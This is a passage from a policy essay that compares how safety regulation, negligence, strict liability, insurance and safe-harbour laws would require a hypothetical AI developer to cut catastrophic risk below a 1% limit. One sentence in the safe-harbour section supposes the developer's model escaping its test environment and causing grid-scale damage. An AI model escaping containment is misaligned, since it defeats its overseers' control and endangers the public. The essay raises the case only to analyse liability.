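HSE also tells companies to compare each option with the present situation, so the result depends on how options are grouped, as it did for the ratio of benefit to burden. With a factor of 1.5, A and B would pass as a package, but B alone would fail if Larkfield had already run A. A company could exploit this by buying its precautions one at a time. HSE's instruction to choose the combination with the least remaining risk makes that harder, but only if the inspector sees all the options at once.

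A precaution that Larkfield may refuse today could become mandatory when it builds its next model. HSE accepts that adding equipment to an old plant can cost far more than designing it into a new one. If isolated hardware would cost $250 million when planned from the start and still removed $100 million of expected loss, its ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 100 to 2.5. Under a disproportion factor of three, Larkfield would then have to install it.

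### Individual risk and mass death

Two parts of HSE's system would give very different results for Larkfield's own figures. The earlier estimate of each person's yearly chance of dying, based on 100,000 random deaths, was one in ten million. That is a tenth of the one-in-a-million limit, so the risk to each individual is broadly acceptable.

But HSE also considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if a single accident killing 50 or more people is more likely than one in 5,000 a year. Larkfield's 0.8%, or one in 125, is forty times that limit, for an accident that would kill 2,000 times as many people. The withdrawn guidance on major accidents assumed that the acceptable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. On that assumption, the limit for 100,000 deaths would be one in ten million a year, and Larkfield's risk would be 80,000 times the limit. Running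 A and B would reduce it only to 40,000 times the limit.

HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and extrapolating it from 50 deaths to 100,000 is speculative. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt Larkfield's limit, even before we consider what obligations the company has when risk is below it. The rest of the comparison assumes that a regulator has approved the 1% limit and that the risk at 0.8% is tolerable.

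The British test also counts only the company's own costs as the cost of a precaution. HSE's calculation would therefore include the $200 million for programme A, but not the deaths of 1,000 hospital patients during the six-month delay. Inspectors could consider those deaths separately, since HSE also says a company shouldn't introduce a measure that creates greater risks than it removes. But HSE's examples concern dangers that a measure creates, such as workers falling from scaffolding put up to protect passers-by, so it is unclear whether the loss of a medical benefit would count.

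### The case against gross disproportion

The British rule requires companies to buy some precautions, such as Programme B, that cost more than they are worth by ordinary accounting. HSE defends this as a deliberate bias toward safety, which makes sense if estimates tend to leave out harm. Critics think the bias has become an excuse for endless spending.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court doubted that the statute contains a test of gross disproportion, calling it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation took up the point in November 2025 and proposed legislation under which the only test would be whether a measure is proportionate. The summary in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blames an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and proposes that government,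 not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable.

The government accepted the proposals in March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), it will convene an independent panel on how to interpret the bands, and regulators will revise their guidance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. If "proportionate" came to mean that a precaution must be worth at least what it costs, a nuclear operator would still have a duty to reduce risk below the limit, but it would have to buy only the equivalent of A, not of B.

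### Adequate protection and the US radiation rules

US nuclear law applies a different test to safety improvements once a reactor meets the required level of protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that it may not consider cost when deciding what that requires. Beyond that level, the NRC's backfit rule generally lets it impose changes on existing reactors only if they would substantially increase protection and the increase justifies the cost.

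If Larkfield were a reactor and 1% were adequate protection, the NRC could order it to get below 1% regardless of cost. At 0.8%, the agency could probably still order programme A, which cuts the chance by more than a third and removes more expected loss than it costs, but it couldn't order B. The burden of proof also differs from Britain's. If nobody could tell whether B would remove $50 million or $250 million of expected loss, a British company would have to adopt B unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, whereas the NRC would have to show that B was worth imposing.

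Under a separate principle for radiation doses, nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material have had to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as well as below fixed dose limits. ALARA rests on a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. If the model is right, some risk remains even below the limit, and further precautions could reduce it.

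In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" (quoted in Pillsbury). The NRC (2026) announced on 1 July that it would keep its dose limits but replace ALARA. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers this potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for its own facilities. The American Institute of Physics reported that the NRC's final rules were due in November 2026.

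As AIP explains, the NRC's draft rule still uses the model with no safe threshold but removes the instruction to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The agency thus accepts that a radiation dose below the limit carries some risk, but would no longer impose a general duty to reduce it. This is an example of a regulator moving toward a safety duty that ends at a limit.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the change in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, saying that it eliminates "unnecessary ambiguity" and leaves dose limits unchanged. Operators wouldn't have to change their existing programmes. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports Nieh's view that companies designing small new reactors could move faster if they knew more clearly what they must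 do. The NRC also maintains that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC is abandoning ALARA despite confirming the science that supports it. The objection has merit, but a risk can be real without justifying a legal duty to reduce it. The NRC's case depends on showing that the lost precautions would have done little good for their cost.

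Under the new rule, the NRC would use what it calls a graded approach, with stricter protective measures as potential doses approach the limit. Larkfield might need more safeguards at 0.8% than at 0.4%. Those safeguards would be meant to keep it from exceeding 1%, so this is closer to a duty to stay under the limit than a duty to reduce risk further below it.

### Acceptable risks in medical devices

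The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. Even when they are, manufacturers must still reduce them "as far as possible", first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and then through warnings.

The regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. For example, it doesn't require a defibrillator to deliver too little current to burn the skin if that would make it useless in a cardiac arrest. The definition doesn't mention the manufacturer's costs.

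European guidance on earlier rules with the same phrase made that omission explicit. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the standard for managing risks in medical devices, warned manufacturers not to use British-style reasoning about practicability to bring in economic considerations, and not to disregard negligible risks. These warnings were about the older directives, and the current regulation's reference to the "state of the art" leaves some room for judging what is realistic. But on a strict reading, Larkfield would have to run both A and B, and move its customers to isolated hardware if the model worked as well there.

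The device rule counts benefits to patients but not the manufacturer's costs, while HSE's calculation counts the costs but not the benefits. If programme A made the model worse at diagnosis, Larkfield could cite the loss to patients as a reason to refuse A under the device rule. It would be harder to cite a six-month delay. Lives would be lost during the delay, but the finished model would have the same benefits and lower risks, so its benefit-risk ratio would be better.

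### What each rule requires of A and B

| Rule | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the limit | Not required | Not required |
| Weigh costs and benefits equally | Required | Not required |
| Refuse only if cost is over three times the benefit | Required | Required |
| Reduce as far as possible, ignoring cost | Required | Required |

Companies can plan most easily under a rule that requires nothing more once they meet the limit. Larkfield's engineers know when they have finished, and its investors can estimate what safety will cost. A regulator could still raise the standard, but only openly and for everyone. Stevens also worried that, because industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, requiring the strictest feasible limit for any trace of one could impose enormous costs for benefits too small to notice.

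Reducing small risks can also take effort away from larger ones. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to examine one developer's safety plans this year, and it uses the year to decide whether Larkfield should run B, which would remove $100 million of expected loss. It then can't examine a developer whose model has a 3% chance of the same $100 billion incident, or an expected loss of $3 billion a year. The same could happen inside Larkfield if A and B needed the same scarce engineers and a rule required it to do B first.

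This argument is a better guide to where regulators should look than to what developers owe. Britain's duty applies whether or not an inspector visits, so the regulator can spend its year on the dangerous developer while Larkfield remains legally bound to run A. Excusing Larkfield from B would not necessarily free $200 million for safety elsewhere, because its shareholders might keep the money.

A rule that requires nothing more below the limit also depends on the limit being right. If a legislature underestimated the harm and should have chosen 0.3%, Larkfield at 0.8% would have no legal reason to improve until the law changed. Under the British test, Larkfield would have to run A in the meantime, because whether A is worth its cost doesn't depend on where the limit is. This is a considerable advantage for a new technology, when there is little evidence about where to set a limit. But the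 same lack of evidence makes the British calculation unreliable, because it requires an estimate of how much risk each programme removes. A regulator that can't trust an estimate that the risk is 0.8% also can't be very sure that a programme would reduce it to 0.5%.

HSE's 2001 document explains why regulators combine these approaches. Rules based on fairness give everyone a level of protection that no benefit to others can override, but may force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Rules based on costs and benefits avoid waste, but don't limit the risk one person may bear. Rules based on the best available technology are easy to apply but can be absurd. In HSE's example, a furniture factory would have to be as clean as one making medicines. HSE's own system sets a fairness limit at the top, compares costs with benefits below it, and relies on good practice throughout.

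The device rule makes most sense where users can't judge the danger themselves and manufacturers would otherwise be tempted to trade patients' safety for profit. Both conditions hold for Larkfield. But a company that must buy every possible precaution may decide not to make a useful product. The rule also gives no basis for ranking a $1 million filter above a $10 billion hardware programme, though a sensible regulator would want Larkfield to install the filter first.

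### What AI rules ask after compliance

AI laws mostly regulate what developers must assess and disclose. To see whether a developer's duty diminishes under these laws, it helps to separate duties to reduce risk from duties to report, which include publishing plans, notifying authorities and repeating tests. A company can have many reporting duties and still be free to refuse programme A.

The EU AI Act imposes a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk but sets no numerical limit for that risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail for companies that sign it, and they can use it to show compliance. Signatories to its safety and security chapter define their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and explain their choice. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. Otherwise, they must take further measures,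 which could include restricting or withdrawing the model.

No clause requires a developer whose risks are acceptable to keep adding precautions until further ones are not worth the cost. In that respect, the Code resembles a rule that requires risk reduction only down to a limit, and the developer chooses the limit. The Code is stricter than this suggests, though, because the criteria for acceptable risk must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, changes in the sources of risk, and safeguards that work less well than expected. If directors trust their estimate only to within a factor of two, they would again need programme A to meet the standard, while B would remain optional.

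The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, so the standard for compliance can rise as methods improve. This is a technology-based rule of the kind HSE described. If B used a method that had become standard across the industry, Larkfield might have to adopt it regardless of the 1% limit. Larkfield would have little reason under the Code to adopt the method if no other developer used it.

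One provision lightens a company's duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model it has already assessed. The company has less to investigate and may, for example, be able to skip an independent external evaluation, but the risk must still be acceptable. This is reasonable for a smaller version of a well-tested model, but it relies on the first assessment being right. If Larkfield's original model was one of the 5% that passed the test by mistake, the smaller version could be accepted by mistake too.

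A different part of the AI Act comes closer to the medical device rule. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education and medicine, must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provision covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delays these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties depend on how a system is used, so they wouldn't necessarily apply to every model that could cause a catastrophe.

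California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no level of acceptable risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

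SB 53 thus requires a developer to reduce risk only as far as it has promised to in its own framework. If Larkfield has committed only to staying below 1%, SB 53 does not require it to run A. If Larkfield has also promised to run every programme that removes more loss than it costs, it must run A. A cautious lawyer might advise against making that second promise, which is a perverse effect of enforcing voluntary commitments. Larkfield could also change its framework later, but it would have to publish the change with a justification.

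In the RAISE Act, New York chose between the two kinds of duty. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have required more than the developer's own framework did, because a court might have found it unreasonable to leave out a cheap filter even at a risk of 0.8%. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than SB 53 usually requires.

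The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, has less legal force than either state's statute. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might well discover that Larkfield had turned down programme A and tell the board committee, which could then ask the directors to explain why. But the accord doesn't give the auditor or the committee the power to make Larkfield run the programme.

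| Rule | Duty to reduce risk below the developer's own limit | Duty to check and report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Safety margin and state-of-the-art methods | Continues, but lighter for "similarly safe" models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | As far as technically feasible, once in force | Continues after sale |
| SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promises | Continues |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Only what the developer's framework promises | Continues, with faster incident reports |
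| White House Accord | None that anyone can enforce | Voluntary audit |

Penalties also affect how much these duties matter in practice. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If Larkfield had promised programme A in its framework and then quietly dropped it, the maximum fine for one violation would have been 0.5 per cent of what the company saved that year.

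## Liability for harm caused by a developer that complied

A lawsuit could cost Larkfield far more than a fine under SB 53. If the incident happened while its chance was 0.8%, the victims could sue for up to $100 billion. Larkfield would argue that it had met its 1% limit, which would help its defense in most American courts but wouldn't decide the case.

### Negligence and the next precaution

The victims would usually have to claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while a tug's crew were adjusting mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have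 called for help in time to keep it afloat, so the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

Under Judge Learned Hand's test, someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. In the case he was deciding, the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving barges about, so he thought it fair to expect a barge to have an attendant on board during working hours.

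For a developer that has already taken some precautions, *PL* has to mean the expected loss that the next precaution would remove. Larkfield is negligent if it leaves out programme A, which removes more expected loss than it costs, but not if it leaves out programme B, which does not. The 1% limit isn't part of the formula. Negligence is therefore a legal version of marginal obligation, though it requires less of Larkfield than the British rule of gross disproportion does.

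Few courts use a numerical formula to decide negligence. A judge normally tells the jury to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the jurors weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it as best they can.

### Compliance and custom as evidence

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. The third Restatement keeps this rule and treats compliance as evidence of care. Breaking a safety statute, however, is normally negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident. If the 1% limit were statutory, Larkfield would probably be found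 negligent at 1.2%, but at 0.8% its compliance would only be evidence of care.

Courts treat the two cases differently because legislators usually write minimum requirements and can't foresee every situation. Compliance is stronger evidence of reasonable care if the rule's makers considered the precaution in dispute. If a regulator had studied programme A and decided that developers didn't need it, Larkfield could argue that informed people had already weighed the same costs and benefits. If the regulator had never heard of A, meeting the 1% limit would show very little about whether leaving A out was careless.

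Larkfield might add that no other developer runs anything like programme A. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather reports that sent other tugs into harbour. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues write in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that going without a receiver was common practice, and that the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must make the final decision on what care requires.

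Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal force, because courts can use them to judge what was reasonable. Victims can use a developer's failure to follow a well-known standard as evidence against it. A developer can use its compliance as evidence in its defense, but may still lose if a cheap further precaution was available.

### When compliance ends the claim

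The main exception is federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, which includes most tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a full review, and the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barred state-law claims that the device should have been safer than the agency required. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim by a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection, even though the agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had expressly pre-empted state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs, and the drug's manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for approval.

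The closest case to Larkfield's arose from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which local residents sued the plant's operators. A federal appeals court held in 1995 that the federal dose limits defined the operators' duty of care. It refused to add the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, partly because each jury would then set its own limit. The operators still had a regulatory duty to reduce doses further below the limit, but residents couldn't hold them liable for failing to do so.

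Some states give compliance more weight without making it conclusive. Texas courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. The injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public.

Larkfield has no comparable federal approval to cite. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would pre-empt, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, while leaving generally applicable consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place. None of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. If Congress passed such a law, courts would have to decide whether it also blocked tort claims about how a model was built. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping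 Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a Senate discussion draft that would instead let victims sue developers for negligence and under strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was.

### What the developer gains by going further

Suppose a court would treat a 0.5% chance of harm as due care, so a developer at that level is not negligent. Larkfield has run programme A and is at 0.5%. Its engineers then find a new measure that costs $50 million a year and would cut the chance to 0.4%, reducing expected loss by $100 million.

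| Yearly chance | Expected loss | Expected liability under negligence | Expected liability under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| 0.5% | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| 0.4% | $400 million | None | $400 million |

A negligence rule gives Larkfield a very strong reason to reach 0.5%. Programme A costs $200 million and saves Larkfield $800 million in expected liability, even though it removes only $300 million of expected loss. But once Larkfield has met the standard of due care, the new measure would cost $50 million and save it nothing in expected liability. Under strict liability, the measure would save Larkfield $100 million, so Larkfield would buy it. Larkfield would still refuse the original programme B, which costs $200 million for the same reduction.

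However, the new measure passes Hand's test. A court that knew about it would find Larkfield negligent for leaving it out, and due care would then mean 0.4%. If courts always knew which precautions were worth their cost, both rules would lead developers to take the same ones. The rules differ here because victims suing for negligence have to identify something Larkfield should have done, and they are unlikely to think of a method known only to its engineers. Larkfield may prefer not to look for such methods, since finding one could raise the standard it has to meet. Under strict liability, nobody outside the company needs to know the measure exists.

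Victims also have to prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. If Larkfield had never run programme A, the chance of an incident would have been 0.8% instead of 0.5%, so A would have prevented three in eight incidents, or 37.5%. This is below the usual standard of more likely than not. Without better evidence of how the incident happened, the victims would lose, and the $800 million in the table would fall to zero. Investigators can often find such evidence after a factory accident, but it may be much harder to find for a model whose behaviour even its developer can't fully explain.

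Negligence also does little to limit the scale of a developer's activities. Larkfield might consider a new market that would earn it $300 million a year but add $400 million in expected harm, even with every reasonable precaution. It would enter under negligence but not under strict liability. If customers in that market would gain another $1 billion, entry would benefit society, but strict liability would still deter it because Larkfield would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit.

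Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat the training and deployment of some advanced models as abnormally dangerous activities, as they already treat blasting with explosives. He doubts that negligence would give developers enough incentive, because courts would look for a specific precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, a developer could take every recognised precaution and still release a very dangerous model.

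If Weil is right, the law can keep giving developers a financial reason to make their models safer without deciding whether they have a duty to do so. Larkfield would do nothing wrong by declining the $50 million measure, but it would owe compensation if the incident happened, and that prospect would make the measure worth buying.

### Losses larger than the company

Strict liability gives Larkfield this incentive only if it can pay. If Larkfield has $20 billion in assets, the incident would bankrupt it, but its owners wouldn't have to pay the other $80 billion. With a 0.5% chance of the incident, Larkfield's expected liability would be $100 million, not $500 million. The new measure would save Larkfield only $20 million, so the company wouldn't spend $50 million on it. Larkfield would need at least $50 billion in assets for the measure to pay for itself.

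Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that negligence can work better than strict liability for such companies, because they can avoid all liability by taking due care. Under negligence, programme A would be worth buying if Larkfield had $25 billion, assuming the victims could prove that its absence caused the harm. Under strict liability, Larkfield would need about $67 billion. With $20 billion, it wouldn't buy programme A under either rule.

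Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) for using regulation and liability together. A regulator can require precautions even from a company that could never pay for the harm, or that victims would struggle to sue. Liability makes use of what a company knows about its own risks, which is often more than the regulator knows. A regulator that can't tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. Shavell thought this standard could be lower if companies could also be sued, because the threat of lawsuits would make unusually dangerous companies take more precautions than it required.

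This combination works only if compliance isn't a complete defence. A 1% limit might be sensible for a typical developer whose next precaution costs too much. But Larkfield knows it has a cheaper precaution in programme A, and liability could make it take that precaution. For a $100 billion incident, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent, so the regulator would have to rely less on liability and set a stricter standard than it would for harms that companies can afford.

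Weil proposes that courts strengthen the threat by awarding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. For example, a $50 million accident caused by the same weakness might be ten times as likely as Larkfield's catastrophe. If every precaution reduced both risks in proportion, adding $8 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, which Larkfield could afford, would make up for the $80 billion it couldn't pay after the larger one. But a court would have to estimate how much more likely the smaller accident was, and some catastrophes may come without smaller accidents first. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would have to change their rules.

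### Insurance

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. If the law made Larkfield insure the $80 billion that it couldn't pay itself, a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss would be $400 million a year at an annual risk of 0.5% and $320 million at 0.4%. The new measure would save Larkfield $80 million in premiums and $20 million in expected losses that it still bore, so it would again be worth buying at $50 million.

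But the insurer has to be able to tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.4% risk. If it charges $400 million either way, Larkfield saves only $20 million and won't buy the measure. Insurance can even make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent enough accidents to outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-checking.

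Trout thinks insurance is most useful for catastrophic accidents that ordinary market pressures don't give companies enough reason to prevent. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer covering a few major developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it covers, which would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since the premiums would stay within the corporate group. He doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government intervention.

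Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so his employer could benefit from a requirement to buy insurance, though it didn't fund the research. It is also unclear whether any insurer could supply $80 billion of cover. US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on what the industry pays doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. Someone else has to bear any loss above the cap, and the operator has no financial reason to prevent that loss.

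### Trading certification for protection

A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI developers. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers at least once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that earned a certificate couldn't be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

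If a criminal gang used Larkfield's model to attack a power grid, certification would defeat the victims' claims, even if Larkfield had carelessly turned down the $50 million measure. If the model escaped from Larkfield's own test environment and caused the same damage, the victims could still sue.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. An electricity company may be liable if it neglects its power lines and they start a fire, but nobody expects it to compensate the victims of a customer's crimes. He argues that intelligence can contribute to almost any harm, so developers' liability for all foreseeable misuse would have no natural limit. He also thinks juries are badly placed to write the first safety standards for AI. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with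 85% under the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

The comparison with the telephone is weaker where a developer can prevent misuse at reasonable cost. Larkfield can refuse a request to plan an attack on a power grid, whereas a telephone company would have to listen to its customers' calls to prevent the same misuse. According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. A negligence rule could follow the same principle without making developers liable for every crime committed with a model.

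The scope of a safe harbour matters as much as the standard. Ball allows for a narrower version that protects developers only against smaller claims, such as less than $500 million in property damage. Larkfield would then remain liable for its $100 billion incident. Illinois legislators considered nearly the opposite in SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. Quartz (2026) reported that the bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Larkfield could qualify without showing that its risk was below 1%. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass.

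### Whether the trade makes people safer

Supporters of safe harbours say these rules give developers certainty. A court decides what counted as due care only after an accident, so Larkfield can't be sure today that the court will choose 0.5%. That uncertainty may lead Larkfield to abandon useful products or spend too much on defending itself. Ball notes that unpredictable liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine manufacturers, day-care providers and many others in the 1980s.

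But uncertainty can also lead developers to take worthwhile precautions. Suppose that Larkfield, with its risk at 0.5%, thinks there is a 20% chance that a court would find it negligent after an incident. Its expected liability is then $100 million. If the new measure would cut the risk to 0.4% and the chance of a negligence finding to 5%, expected liability would fall to $20 million. That $80 million reduction would exceed the measure's $50 million cost. A certificate that guaranteed protection at 0.5% would remove this reason to adopt the measure.

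A safe harbour at 1% would do more damage, because Larkfield could refuse programme A as well. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill with a broader safe harbour than Ball's, warned that certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than certification required. Companies using a certified model might avoid examining it, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards.

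Ball replies to the last point that the commission could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, which would remove protection from all its clients. That gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it also makes the commission reluctant to act against one whose other clients have done nothing wrong. Annual audits and revised standards would help with the problem of developers doing no more than the standards require, since developers would have to keep up as the standards changed. But these measures wouldn't help with a precaution that the certifier hadn't heard of, or one discovered the week after an audit.

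In *A New Section 230* (2025), Brad Carson argues that Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, weakened social media companies' incentive to design for children's safety. This is a warning about broad immunity, but only limited evidence against certification, because platforms didn't have to meet a safety standard to receive that protection.

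The best argument for a safe harbour is that it might attract developers that would otherwise do much less to prevent harm. If one developer reduced its yearly chance of causing harm from 3% to 1% to qualify, expected loss would fall by $2 billion. That would roughly offset the $2.1 billion added if the safe harbour led seven developers like Larkfield to stay at 0.8% instead of running programme A.

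However, protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer that couldn't pay the damages anyway. A developer with $5 billion in assets and a 3% chance of the incident has an expected liability of only $150 million a year. If reducing that chance to 1% would cost it $300 million, it wouldn't join. A safe harbour therefore appeals most to rich developers, whose behaviour liability already influences, and least to poor and dangerous ones. To reach those, legislators would do better to make the standard compulsory.

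### California's SB 813

California legislators started with a strong safe harbour and gradually removed it. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the first version. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a developer had followed good standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims if a certifier had set bad standards.

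| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a claim against the developer | If Larkfield had skipped the $50 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Victims lose |
| Changes agreed in April 2025 | Court presumes that a certified developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise | Victims can win with evidence of carelessness |
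| January and June 2026 | No protection listed | Ordinary negligence rules apply |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Ordinary negligence rules apply, with the audit as evidence |

The April 2025 change removed most of the protection. Victims who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption that they can defeat with evidence adds little to the developer's defence. By January 2026, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) listed no liability rule in its summary of the bill, though its estimate of court costs still mentioned the presumption. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The complaint somewhat supports the argument that developers want protection in return for taking part.

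The June version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would have had a state commission write a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. A developer could have earned recognition for its extra effort without gaining immunity. Legislators removed the commission and both standards in August.

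The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), lets the state designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also creates no liability solely for failing to comply with such a standard.

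In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm writes that the exact meaning of the audit clause is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause doesn't specify whether an audit counts for or against the developer. It doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit, and it doesn't presume that an audited developer took due care. In practice the clause is close to the Restatements' rule on compliance, under which Larkfield could offer the audit as evidence but a jury could still find Larkfield negligent.

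It is also unclear which standards count. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an August letter opposing the bill, the Business Software Alliance objected that the bill didn't explain who would formally identify a standard or how a court would decide whether one applied. The Alliance also feared that developers would feel forced to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. It asked legislators to say that the absence of an audit couldn't by itself establish negligence, but the final text doesn't say so. The state's criteria for designating auditors aren't due until May 2027, so the clause may have little effect before then.

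An audit could make it easier for victims to win. AB 1405, a companion law on auditors, requires compliance audit reports to set out remedies for any deficiencies they identify. If an auditor found a deficiency at Larkfield and recommended the $50 million measure, the victims wouldn't have to discover the measure themselves. They could use the report to show that Larkfield knew about a precaution worth twice its cost and chose not to take it.

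## When a rival has weaker safeguards

In the example so far, only Larkfield's model could cause the incident. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and that model has a 5% chance per year of causing the same $100 billion in damage. Larkfield's directors could argue that programme A is no longer worth $200 million a year, because people would be in nearly as much danger with it as without it. They might also ask why Larkfield should keep the safeguards it already has, when anyone who dislikes them can use the rival's model.

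The directors are now judging Larkfield by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that already posed by the rival's model. If they are right, a developer can owe less because another company has been careless. Several developers have written versions of this argument into their safety frameworks.

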